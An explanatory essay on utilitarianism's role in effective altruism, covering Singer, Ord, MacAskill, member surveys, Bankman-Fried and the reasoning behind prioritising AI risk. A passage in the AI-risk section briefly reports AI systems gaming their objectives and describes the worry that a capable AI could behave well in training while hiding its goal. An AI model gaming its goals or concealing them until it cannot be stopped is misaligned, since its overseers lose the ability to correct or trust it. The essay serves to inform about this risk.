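# Utilitarianism's role in effective altruism's turn toward AI risk

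## What did effective altruism take from Singer and utilitarianism?

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement of people who do this, which formed between 2007 and 2011 in Oxford and the United States. Most of its early members gave money to charities that fight poverty and disease in poor countries. Within about a decade, the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), had made risks from artificial intelligence a priority.

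One possible explanation for effective altruism's turn toward AI risk is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces at least as much total wellbeing as any alternative. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired several of the movement's founders, is a utilitarian. But his argument in that essay may not depend on utilitarianism, and the movement may have adopted only part of the theory, so it helps to consider each part separately.

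### The parts of utilitarianism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven distinct claims that the classic utilitarians (Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick) held together. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person can accept one and reject another. Five parts matter most for EA:

- Consequentialism: only the goodness of outcomes decides whether an act is right. Breaking a promise is wrong because of its effects on people, and not because somebody promised. Anyone who believes in side constraints rejects this. A side constraint is a moral limit, such as a right, that one may not break merely because breaking it would do more good.
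- Welfarism: the goodness of an outcome consists entirely in the wellbeing of the individuals in it. Some egalitarians disagree, because they think inequality is bad in itself even when it harms nobody.
- Impartiality: a given amount of wellbeing counts the same whoever has it, stranger or daughter. Together with welfarism this makes up impartial welfarism.
- Summing: one can add up wellbeing across people. If enough people have mild headaches, curing them all is better than saving one life, a result that many philosophers refuse to accept.
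- Maximizing: only the best available act is right. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, has the example of Sophie, who can save nobody, 999 people at great cost to herself, or 1,000 people at a still greater cost. On the maximizing view Sophie acts wrongly if she saves 999. Many utilitarians now prefer to speak only of better and worse acts.

The combination creates a problem for utilitarians. In a case philosophers call Transplant, a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Five lives contain more wellbeing than one, so if the details are as described, classical utilitarianism implies that the surgeon ought to do it. Some utilitarians accept this, but most people find it abominable. A believer in side constraints can explain that the killing would violate the patient's right to life.

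### Singer's argument

Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal (now Bangladesh) into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million of that, and had already committed more than £275 million to Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Giving What We Can has reprinted the essay with a later postscript.

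Singer's argument starts from a premise that few people would dispute, that it is bad when people suffer or die because they have no food, shelter or medical care. He then adds a principle, which has two versions. In the strong version, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". This means without causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. In the weaker version, we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Singer thinks the strong version is correct but says the weaker one is enough for the case of Bengal.

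To illustrate, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. One ought to wade in, because muddying one's clothes hardly matters next to the child's death. Relief funds can also prevent deaths, yet people in rich countries spend money on clothes they do not need for warmth. Singer argues that, if the principle holds, they have a duty to give that money away and it is wrong of them not to, though most people would call such a gift generous.

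Singer argues that no principle of impartiality or equality lets us give the refugee less weight than the child because the refugee is ten thousand miles away. Distance used to matter because it was hard to know what remote people needed and to get it to them, but relief workers on the spot and fast transport have mostly removed those obstacles.

Another reply is that millions of other people could help too. If £5 from everyone in my position would be enough to feed the refugees, the reply goes, I need not give more than £5. Singer points out that the others are not giving their £5. My fair share if everyone gave is irrelevant when most people give nothing, just as a crowd of idle bystanders around the pond would not excuse me from going in.

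None of these steps depends on utilitarianism. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in their *Study Guide* to the essay, lay out the argument's premises and note that people who reject consequentialism could accept all of them. Utilitarianism entails Singer's strong principle, but a person can accept the principle without being a utilitarian. Singer says in the postscript that he wanted to persuade anyone who accepted his premises, so he let readers decide for themselves, within limits, what is morally significant. He even cites Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a person has beyond their needs belongs by natural right to the poor.

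Singer's principle differs from utilitarianism in two ways. In a world with no serious suffering left to prevent, it would require nothing, while a maximizing utilitarian would still have to make people happier. Its clause about acts that are "wrong in itself" also leaves room for rights. A reader who thinks the Transplant surgeon would be committing murder can accept the principle without concluding that the surgeon should go ahead, since the sacrifice at issue is of the giver's own money. The argument does take two ideas from the list above, impartiality (at least about distance) and theView that suffering is bad whoever suffers it. It doesn't need the claims that wellbeing is the only good and that only outcomes matter.

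### Does the argument demand too much?

The strong principle requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them and their families as much suffering as it would relieve. As Singer acknowledges, this would leave them in very nearly the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee. Many philosophers take this as evidence that the principle is false, because they think morality cannot require so much. Singer replies that the conclusion is a reason to doubt our ordinary moral standards, not his argument. Whether this is convincing depends on how much one trusts ordinary moral judgement, and his opponents have no particular reason to concede.

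The weaker principle is a better defence, because becoming destitute is plainly a morally significant loss. But there is always another child to save, and although each gift may cost only a trivial amount, a long enough series of them would take up a person's whole life. Chappell and Meissner therefore suggest applying the test to the whole pattern of giving, so that a sacrifice counts as significant if it belongs to a series that adds up to something significant. Read this way, the principle lets people keep their friendships, raise their children and pursue serious projects, but it still requires far more than nearly anyone gives.

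The philosopher John Arthur made the opposite objection, that Singer's weaker principle requires too little. If readers decide for themselves what is significant, a person who sincerely cares about dressing well can escape the duty. Singer conceded this in the postscript, but thought most people would admit to spending considerable sums on things that do not matter by their own standards.

The movement's founders avoided the dispute over demandingness by specifying a modest share of income. In *Giving isn't demanding*, MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord (2018) defend a "very weak principle of sacrifice": most middle-class people in affluent countries ought to use at least 10 per cent of their income to improve the lives of others effectively. They argue that this duty is too modest for the demandingness objection to apply. This seems right, but the principle is much weaker than the strong one Singer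 believed. Recruitment was another reason to move away from Singer's principle. According to MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, Giving What We Can, the Oxford organisation that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, tried presenting the pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and found that "opportunity" worked much better.

### Which way of helping?

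Singer's essay offers little guidance to a reader who already agrees to give and wants to know where. Singer writes that if population control would prevent more famine in the long run than food aid, then one should support population control, and the postscript adds that aid should be of whatever type is most effective. But the essay provides no method for identifying that type and doesn't suggest that the differences might be enormous. It also doesn't cover the distant future, and goes no further ahead than the refugees' children. Howes (2016), in *Peter Singer's effective altruism*, splits the movement's message into "give more" and "give more effectively", and finds Singer's influence obvious in the first and less obvious in the second. Singer has supported Oxfam since he was a student, although the effects of its advocacy are hard to measure.

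Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, added an argument about cost-effectiveness. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), he imagines a budget of $40,000 for fighting blindness. Training one guide dog and its new owner in the United States costs about that much. Surgery for trachoma, an eye infection common in parts of Africa, costs less than $20 per patient cured, so the same money could cure more than 2,000 people. If people matter equally, the surgery is more than 2,000 times better, and a donor who buys the dog loses about 99.95 per cent of the good the money could have done.

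The comparison's arithmetic is correct, but its medical claims are shaky. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), a post on an EA forum, objected that the surgery mostly prevents blindness rather than curing it, and that many patients would never have gone blind anyway. The post cited a rough calculation by the charity evaluator GiveWell of one case of blindness averted for every 6 to 20 successful operations, at $20 to $60 an operation. Those figures give between 33 and 333 cases averted for the price of a guide dog. A doctor married to Ord replied that $100 per case was a fair estimate, which would mean 400 cases averted. Singer, who had used the example in a 2013 talk, admitted that he had wrongly said "curing", but added that the point would be just as strong at 400 to one, or even at 40.

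Singer's moral point holds even at 40 to one, because a donor who buys a guide dog instead of funding eye surgery still gives up 97.5 per cent of the good the money could have done. But Kaufman reports in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* that effective altruists have mostly stopped using the example to persuade people, because no eye-surgery charity has high-quality evidence to show a donor who asks where to send the money. They are more likely to cite charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, whose bednets save a life for about $5,000.

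Ord's case does not depend on the guide dog example, because he also compared 108 health interventions, using estimates from a standard reference work. These were measured in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which health economists use to compare different illnesses. A condition's DALYs are the years it takes off a life plus the years lived with it, weighted by severity. Dying five years early after ten years of deafness, with deafness weighted at a third, comes to 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs. Ord found that the interventions ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. On these figures, the same money would do 15,000 times as much good if spent on the best intervention as on the worst, and 60 times as much as on the median. The estimates are rough, and GiveWell had found major errors in the reference work in 2011, two years before Ord's essay. Ord allowed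 for large errors. If the best interventions were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, the best would still do 150 times as much good as the worst.

Ord thinks this argument requires no utilitarianism, since every plausible ethical theory gives consequences some weight, and in these choices no right or virtue counts against the option with better consequences. That is persuasive for a donor with a fixed budget and only permissible options. But Ord's reasoning relies on impartiality and summing more openly than Singer's does. The guide dog case needs only a mild form of summing, because each surgery patient stands to gain at least as much as the dog's owner. DALYs go further by letting many small benefits outweigh a few large ones, which a critic of summing could reject. Someone who thinks that Americans owe more to fellow Americans could also object, but to prefer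 the dog at 40 to one, they would have to count a compatriot's blindness as more than 40 times as important as a foreigner's.

### The founding of the movement

The organisations that became EA began separately, and only some had philosophical origins. GiveWell began with eight friends in the finance industry who wanted to know where to donate and could not get useful answers from charities or foundations. In 2007, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and began to evaluate charities full time. GiveWell later incubated Open Philanthropy.

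Singer's influence in Oxford was direct. As a student, Ord wrote an essay on global poverty that borrowed Singer's pond comparison. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the essay concluded that one ought to forgo a luxury whenever doing so can save a life. Ord decided to live on a limited income and give away the rest, and then he and the philosopher William MacAskill looked for others willing to give. Giving What We Can launched in November 2009 with 23 members (Giving What We Can, 2019). Within a year it had 64 members, who had pledged $21 million. When Howes asked why a public response to the 1972 essay had taken almost forty years, Singer suggested that the internet had let like-minded people find one another, whereas before each might have concluded, "Well, I'm a bit odd."

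By 2011 the Oxford group was also running 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and it wanted a legal body to hold both projects. That December, seventeen people voted on a name and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. The words the group had considered included "utilitarian" and "consequentialist". MacAskill, who voted, later defined effective altruism as an attempt to maximize the good, which he tentatively understood as wellbeing, with everyone's counted equally.

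## Is effective altruism a form of utilitarianism?

The group that named the Centre for Effective Altruism considered the word "utilitarian" but did not choose it. MacAskill and Ord have since insisted that the word does not describe the movement either, while many critics have insisted that it does. The two sides are often talking about different things, because "effective altruism" can mean either an idea or the thousands of people in the movement and their habits of reasoning. A definition of the idea may reveal little about the people.

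### MacAskill's definition

In his 2019 chapter, MacAskill set out to design a definition of effective altruism that matched what effective altruists do and that people with many different moral views could accept. His definition has two parts. The first is research, using evidence and careful reasoning, into how to "maximize the good with a given unit of resources", where the good tentatively means wellbeing, counted impartially. The second is acting on the findings to try to improve the world.

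The definition describes research and action, and contains no claim about what anybody ought to do. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 70 per cent wanted a definition free of moral claims and 20 per cent disagreed, while 80 per cent opposed including a duty to sacrifice and 12.5 per cent favoured it. Singer described EA differently that year, writing that a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can, although he later endorsed the Centre's non-moral wording. Ordinary members seem to have been closer to Singer's 2015 view. When a 2017 survey asked 1,843 of them whether EA was more an opportunity or an obligation, 56.5 per cent chose duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent chose opportunity. The question had no option for "both", which 42 per cent had picked in 2015.

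People can do more good by giving more or by giving better, but the phrase "with a given unit of resources" limits MacAskill's definition to giving better. Someone who sets aside 1 per cent of their income and spends it as well as possible is maximizing in his sense, but a utilitarian would also ask whether they should give some of the other 99 per cent.

Impartial welfarism had weaker support among the leaders, with 52.5 per cent for including it in the definition and 25 per cent against. Impartiality excludes people who give more weight to their compatriots' wellbeing, and welfarism excludes those who value art or biodiversity for its own sake. But the definition doesn't require simply adding up wellbeing, so egalitarians fit it, and so do prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody worse off. "Tentatively" means that impartial welfarism is a working assumption.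 MacAskill says the movement would revise it if it became convinced that the best way to do good was to promote something other than wellbeing.

### The category-mistake argument

In their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill and Pummer (2020) say that equating EA with utilitarianism is a category mistake, because utilitarianism is a theory about which acts are right and EA is a project, which cannot be true or false. They argue that to see the point of the project, one need only believe that we have some reason to benefit others, whoever they are, and more reason the greater the benefit, other things being equal. Kantians and virtue ethicists can believe this too.

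Always trying to do the most good might involve lying, stealing and neglecting one's family, which is a problem for MacAskill and Pummer's definition of effective altruism. They first reply that nobody has to pursue any project constantly, but admit that this is not wholly satisfactory, because a perfect effective altruist might still have to do these things. They therefore add to the definition that one tries to do the most good "without violating constraints".

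The argument is correct, but effective altruists could still all reason from utilitarianism, just as all the planners in a city could reason from the same economic theory even though town planning isn't one. Most people who ask whether EA is utilitarian want to know what effective altruists assume when they judge one outcome to be better than another.

Ord gives a historical version of the same defence. In *Reflecting on the Last Year* (2023), a talk to an EA conference, he recalls studying utilitarianism at Oxford and says he does not endorse it. He thinks it reaches the wrong conclusion in some cases, and that imperfect attempts to follow it can turn out very badly. But he found in it two ideas that hardly anyone disputed and hardly anyone had followed up: that producing good outcomes matters a great deal, in addition to avoiding harm, and that it matters how many people one helps. In 2010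 he began calling these ideas "positive ethics", and they became a main ingredient of EA. He compares EA to environmentalism and feminism, which people join without expecting a complete moral theory.

Ord holds that EA is compatible with almost any ethics that gives great weight to saving one life and ten times as much weight to saving ten. The second condition is stronger than it looks. Someone choosing between a charity that saves one life and a charity that saves ten only needs to believe that ten is better, but the ratio matters once there is risk. A 20 per cent chance of saving ten people is worth more than saving one for certain only if ten lives count for more than five times as much as one. That is a claim about adding up wellbeing that some opponents of utilitarianism reject.

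### The critics' case

The philosopher Savannah Pearlman took the opposing view in *Is Effective Altruism Inherently Utilitarian?*, a 2021 post on the Blog of the APA. She grants that effective altruists would not kill one patient to save five. But if they only wanted people to do good, she argues, they would not object to a donor whose charity is a hundredth as effective as the best one. Since they do object, she reasons, they must believe that people ought to do good as effectively as possible. She concludes that impartial maximizing is essential to effective altruism, which makes it "inherently Utilitarian in character", and that objections to utilitarianism are therefore fair objections to effective altruism.

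A commenter on the post answered by separating three utilitarian claims: nothing is off limits if it maximizes the good, there is no limit to what morality can demand of us, and whatever resources we do devote to helping should go where they help most. Effective altruists need to accept only the third, and the best-known objections to utilitarianism concern the first two. For example, the Transplant objection, that utilitarianism would have a surgeon kill one patient to save five others with the organs, does not apply to effective altruists who reject such killing.

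The commenter is right about that, and Pearlman's claim that EA shares utilitarianism's consequentialism conflicts with the limits she has just granted. But the commenter also concedes something, because "You should direct your charity where it does the most good" is a moral claim, though a modest one, and MacAskill deliberately left even conditional duties of this kind out of the definition. Pearlman seems to have noticed something real about how effective altruists talk to one another.

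MacAskill's own account of the movement gives the critics a better case. He reports that all the analyses from its leading research organisations count everyone's interests equally. He thinks effective altruists would be unlikely to work on rectifying an injustice if they could do more good overall by leaving it in place. His definition of effective altruism has room for egalitarians, but the habits he describes are those of people who rank outcomes by wellbeing and choose the best one. Several of the movement's most prominent authors, including Singer, are utilitarians or sympathetic to utilitarianism, and newcomers learn how to reason from their books. MacAskill also designed his definition to accommodate many moral views, so it is poor evidence that people in the movement actually hold many.

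Whether effective altruism is utilitarian matters more for some decisions than for others. Amia Srinivasan severely criticized MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in the London Review of Books, but halfway through reading it she set up a regular donation to one of its recommended charities. People can agree that very poor families should have more money without a theory of value. Comparing those families with caged hens, or with people who may never be born, requires deciding what counts and how much. MacAskill and Pummer treat these as open questions for effective altruism to investigate. That is a fair description of the project, but a funder has to allocate its budget before philosophers agree, and will probably fall back on whatever moral assumptions its staff already share.

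### What effective altruists say they believe

MacAskill reports that in the 2017 survey of effective altruists, 52.8 per cent of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism and another 12.6 per cent towards some other form of consequentialism. Virtue ethics attracted 5.2 per cent, and deontology, the family of views based on duties and constraints, 3.9 per cent. The remaining 25.5 per cent had no opinion or did not know the terms. In *EA Survey 2019 Series*, Dullaghan (2019) found that 80.7 per cent identified with consequentialism, mostly utilitarianism, in a survey with 2,513 valid responses.

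This doesn't mean that the movement became more consequentialist between the two surveys, because 88 per cent of respondents with an opinion in 2017 had already chosen a consequentialist view. It is also unclear what the answers mean. MacAskill talked to one respondent who thought that utilitarianism was any moral theory one could represent with a utility function, a definition that would include many theories Bentham would have rejected.

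Both surveys were open to anyone, and Dullaghan warns that the 2019 sample leans towards people who follow EA media. Such people may have read more moral philosophy than, say, a doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to buy bednets. The figures are also old. In a discussion of *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, the survey team said it had previously asked about moral philosophy.

An informal poll of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism is more revealing, although it is tiny. Of about 40 people, 31 responded, and 30 answered a question about their approach to morality, which allowed multiple answers. Ten called themselves very consequentialist. Thirteen said they leaned consequentialist for decisions such as what their projects should work on, but took a more mundane approach to daily life. Enthusiasm for moral uncertainty was also among the most popular answers. The organiser wrote the questions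 in a hurry, and the quarter of staff who did not respond may think differently.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute about definitions. A substantial minority of effective altruists are not consequentialists, so one can take part without being one. But the critics are right that consequentialism is the usual starting point. The staff who apply it only at work may keep promises and favour their friends like anybody else, and still reason much as a utilitarian would when they choose which problems deserve money.

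### Sam Bankman-Fried

The hardest case for MacAskill and Ord is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority). FTX collapsed in November 2022. Alameda had been spending FTX customers' money, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

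In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", and he said yes (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried did not refuse, but he added that the two Earths must not interact. Otherwise people from one might have settled the other anyway, and the copy would not double the value.

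Playing has a higher expected value than not playing. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so one round is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, slightly more than the one we have. The same calculation applies in every later round, so a person who cares only about expected value never has a reason to stop. After ten rounds there is about a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise there is nothing left. Utilitarianism alone doesn't require anyone to accept this, because a claim about how much wellbeing is best doesn't settle how to treat risk. Bankman-Fried also believed that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare, which he said he felt "very strongly about". *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) records that Judge Kaplan, at the sentencing, called him a man "willing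 to flip a coin" over life on Earth.

Other effective altruists had encouraged a milder version of this attitude. The podcast's introduction, which *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* reproduces, called his high-risk approach to philanthropy "totally rational". A person spending money on themselves should prefer a certain $1 billion to a 10 per cent chance of $15 billion, because they would soon run out of useful things to buy. A donor can keep helping more people, so they may prefer the gamble, which has an expected value of $1.5 billion. On 17 November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a notice to the episode saying it no longer endorsed him as a positive example.

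MacAskill responds to the charge that EA licensed Bankman-Fried's fraud by saying that the movement has always recognized side constraints. In his 2019 chapter, he mentions a strong norm against reasoning that the end justifies the means, and describes effective altruists as open to any method that violates no side constraint. In a later interview with the political theorist Yascha Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he says that people should not take work that is seriously unethical by common-sense standards, even to donate the proceeds. He calls it "a matter of great shame" that he introduced Bankman-Fried to EA. He attributes the fraud mostly to the corrupting effect of power and success on an arrogant man, in an industry with too little oversight.

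EA's leaders had put this constraint in writing years before FTX collapsed, which answers the accusation that EA, as they described it, permits theft. It is a weaker answer to the accusation that EA attracted a man like Bankman-Fried and then gave him reasons to be reckless. If EA makes no moral claims, it cannot supply the constraints, and members have to bring their own. A thoroughgoing utilitarian will bring none, or will treat them as rules of thumb. Side constraints also don't rule out gambling by a donor whose money is honestly his own, and 80,000 Hours had praised that part of Bankman-Fried's thinking.

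Ord puts more of the blame on bad utilitarian reasoning. In the same 2023 talk, he says that Bankman-Fried was a committed utilitarian before he heard of EA, and increasingly seems to have been a "naive utilitarian", someone who tries to calculate the best act each time. Utilitarian philosophers have warned against this for two centuries, because people calculate badly and in their own favour. They recommend deciding by whatever method leads to good results, which usually means following ordinary morality. Ord says Bankman-Fried had heard of such refinements but seems to have dismissed them as soft. Ord also thinks raiding customers' deposits would have been immoral even if the bets had paid off and everyone had got their money back, a judgement a strict utilitarian would find hard to make.

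Ord also draws a lesson about maximizing. If happiness is only one of the things that matter, pursuing it alone will at first improve the world both in happiness and overall, but pursuing the last few per cent of possible happiness may destroy much of what else matters. Karnofsky had given a similar warning before the collapse. Ord would rather effective altruists aimed for excellence than for the maximum. He also thinks they have neglected character. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes virtue as a multiplier on a person's impact that for most people lies somewhere between −1 and +1. A flawed character can therefore turn a large benefit into a large harm, and he names Bankman-Fried as an apparent example.

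Nobody can say how much of the fraud came from moral theory. Ord admits that he does not know how much came from greed, vanity or shame, and many people with no knowledge of utilitarianism have stolen from customers. I would therefore not treat the case as evidence that utilitarianism causes fraud. It is better evidence that a movement's most powerful member can ignore the constraints in its official definition.

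### MacAskill's newer view of the good

In April 2026 MacAskill published *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), which proposes a replacement for the total view of what makes outcomes good. The theory grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. On the total view, an outcome is better the larger its sum of wellbeing, so adding happy people makes it better. MacAskill thinks there are fairly strong arguments for the total view, but he finds some of its implications very hard to accept. It implies that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous paradise is better than a guaranteed wonderful future. It also implies that the best use of the universe's resources might be to fill the universe with copies of whichever life yields the most wellbeing per unit of resource.

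His solution is to value variety in itself. He pictures every kind of experience as a spot on a colour wheel with small lights above it. Each good experience brightens its own spot and the area nearby, but further similar experiences add less, and each spot has a maximum brightness. In a simplified version with nine regions, a region with x units of wellbeing is worth x/(x + 1). One unit gives 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount gives 1. A world of identical lives can light at most six regions, so its value stays below 6, while a varied world can approach 9. Because total value has a ceiling, a tiny chance of an immense benefit no longer outweighs everything else.

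The Saturation View departs from classical utilitarianism, and even from MacAskill's 2019 definition. Two worlds could contain the same people, each exactly as well off in both, but with far more varied experiences in one. The worlds are equally good by the 2019 chapter's formal test of impartial welfarism, but the more varied one can be better on the Saturation View.

MacAskill suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies of an experience to get halfway to the ceiling, and that in smaller worlds his view would closely approximate the total view. With a ceiling that high, someone maximizing expected value would still accept Cowen's gamble for dozens of rounds, by which time the chance that anything survived would be far below one in a million. MacAskill's view also only ranks outcomes, so it leaves open whether people may violate rights to reach the better ones.

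MacAskill does not ask readers to believe the theory outright, and thinks its treatment of suffering is its weakest point. If the badness of suffering saturates too, then in a world that already contains enough suffering, one barely happy life could justify adding a vast amount of similar suffering. He argues that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get faces a similar problem when combined with expected value. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes the more basic objection that MacAskill still imagines experience as something to measure, score and add up. That description seems fair. He has given up the simple sum, mainly because of what it implies about worlds vastly larger than ours, but he still judges outcomes by the experiences in them and looks for the best total score.

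## Why does trying to do the most good point toward AI risk?

Most early effective altruists gave to charities that fight poverty, but many later came to favour another cause. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42 per cent of the 1,944 people who answered the question said their top cause had changed since they joined the movement. Of those who changed, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty, and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Fewer people seem to have moved towards global poverty, since 84 per cent of the respondents who chose it when limited to one broad cause had never changed their top cause.

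In the 2024 survey, which had about 1,850 respondents, 35 per cent rated AI risks a top priority and 30 per cent gave that rating to global health and poverty. But Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that when respondents divided up EA's resources, they still gave an average of 36.6 per cent to causes that help people in the near term, compared with 35 per cent to longtermist causes, with most of the rest going to animals. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had made AI risk a priority in 2016, so these figures don't show whether members led the funder or followed it.

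### The argument in steps

The usual argument starts from EA's aim of doing as much good as possible and adds five claims:

1. Future people count as much as people alive today. This is a moral claim. It extends impartiality from distance to time, and many people who are not utilitarians accept it.
2. There could be vastly more future people than present ones. This is factual.
3. We should choose whatever has the highest expected value. This is a claim about risk, which utilitarianism alone does not settle.
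4. AI could end that future or spoil it. This is factual.
5. Work done now can lower the risk. This is factual too.

The first claim, that future people matter, can mean two things. It can mean that a person living in 2200 will matter as much as we do, so we should not poison their water. It can also mean that it would be a loss if that person never existed. Someone can accept the first meaning and reject the second, but the argument that extinction would be an enormous loss because of all the lives it prevents requires the total view or something close to it. That view is the most distinctively utilitarian part of the argument, and some utilitarians reject it.

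The evidence about AI risk is partly experimental and partly guesswork. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe systems that scored well in ways their designers did not intend. One paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the stage, but kept heading right when researchers moved the coin. These mistakes were harmless, but Shulman and Thornley worry that a much more capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to behave well during training and hide that goal until people could no longer stop it.

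An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10 per cent. He multiplies a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives in that time by a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI causes extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. Both figures rest on personal judgement and predate most of the recent progress in AI.

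### Astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what the total view implies about the distant future several years before effective altruism had a name. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the unused energy of stars. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, the supercluster could support 10²³ people, and every second of delay in settling it would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could also exist as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

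Bostrom thinks that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their overriding goal, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent or less of the available time, while extinction would waste all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

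He adds that the argument also works for non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as they do not think a good life counts for less because it comes later or because many other people also have good lives.

The argument does not work for people who give no weight to merely possible people. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or who will exist. Extinction would then be bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each person alive, and there were six billion people when Bostrom wrote. He puts a disaster of that size in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be "very important but not completely dominating", and donors would have to calculate where their money could do the most good.

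Bostrom also saw a complication. If advanced technology could stop ageing, people alive today would have a strong interest in getting it before they die, and would have to weigh speed against safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everybody instead, launching it now increases life expectancy whenever

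(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. With a gain of only 20 years the limit would be 33 per cent. These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research can reduce the danger over time, then waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years.

Bostrom does not endorse the person-affecting view. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, he calls it a possible component of a more plausible view. But his calculation matters for the role of utilitarianism because a person who rejects the total view may still think that AI is among the most important issues in the world, yet want people to build it much sooner than a total utilitarian would.

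### Counting only people alive today

Counting future people can change which donation saves the most lives, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8,000 of them in expectation, at $125,000 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, so a donor who counts only living people would save more lives by funding bednets or vitamin supplements. But suppose that extinction would also prevent 800 billion future lives, far fewer than Bostrom estimates. If each of those counts as a life lost, the cost of saving a life through AI safety falls to about $1,240, which makes it the better choice.

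If the same $1 billion reduces the risk by one in ten thousand, it saves 800,000 living people in expectation, at $1,250 each. That is less than it costs to save a life through any of GiveWell's charities, even without counting future people, who would strengthen the case. For a donor who counts only the living, reducing the risk and giving to GiveWell's charities break even when $1 billion buys a reduction of between one in 44,000 and one in 28,000.

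Which side of that line AI safety falls on is a factual question, but nobody can answer it with evidence like the many high-quality studies of nets and medicines that GiveWell relies on. The comparison also slightly favors AI safety, because malaria mostly kills children under five, who have more years left to live than the average person.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies use to decide whether a road safety rule is worth its cost. They propose a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

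Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least five in nine. The programme would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if one counts only them.

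The 0.1 percentage point figure is the least certain number here. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar but do not fully defend it. If the true figure were below about 0.06 percentage points, the programme would fail their most cautious version of the test. The programme also mostly targets pandemics, which account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemized costs, while AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion.

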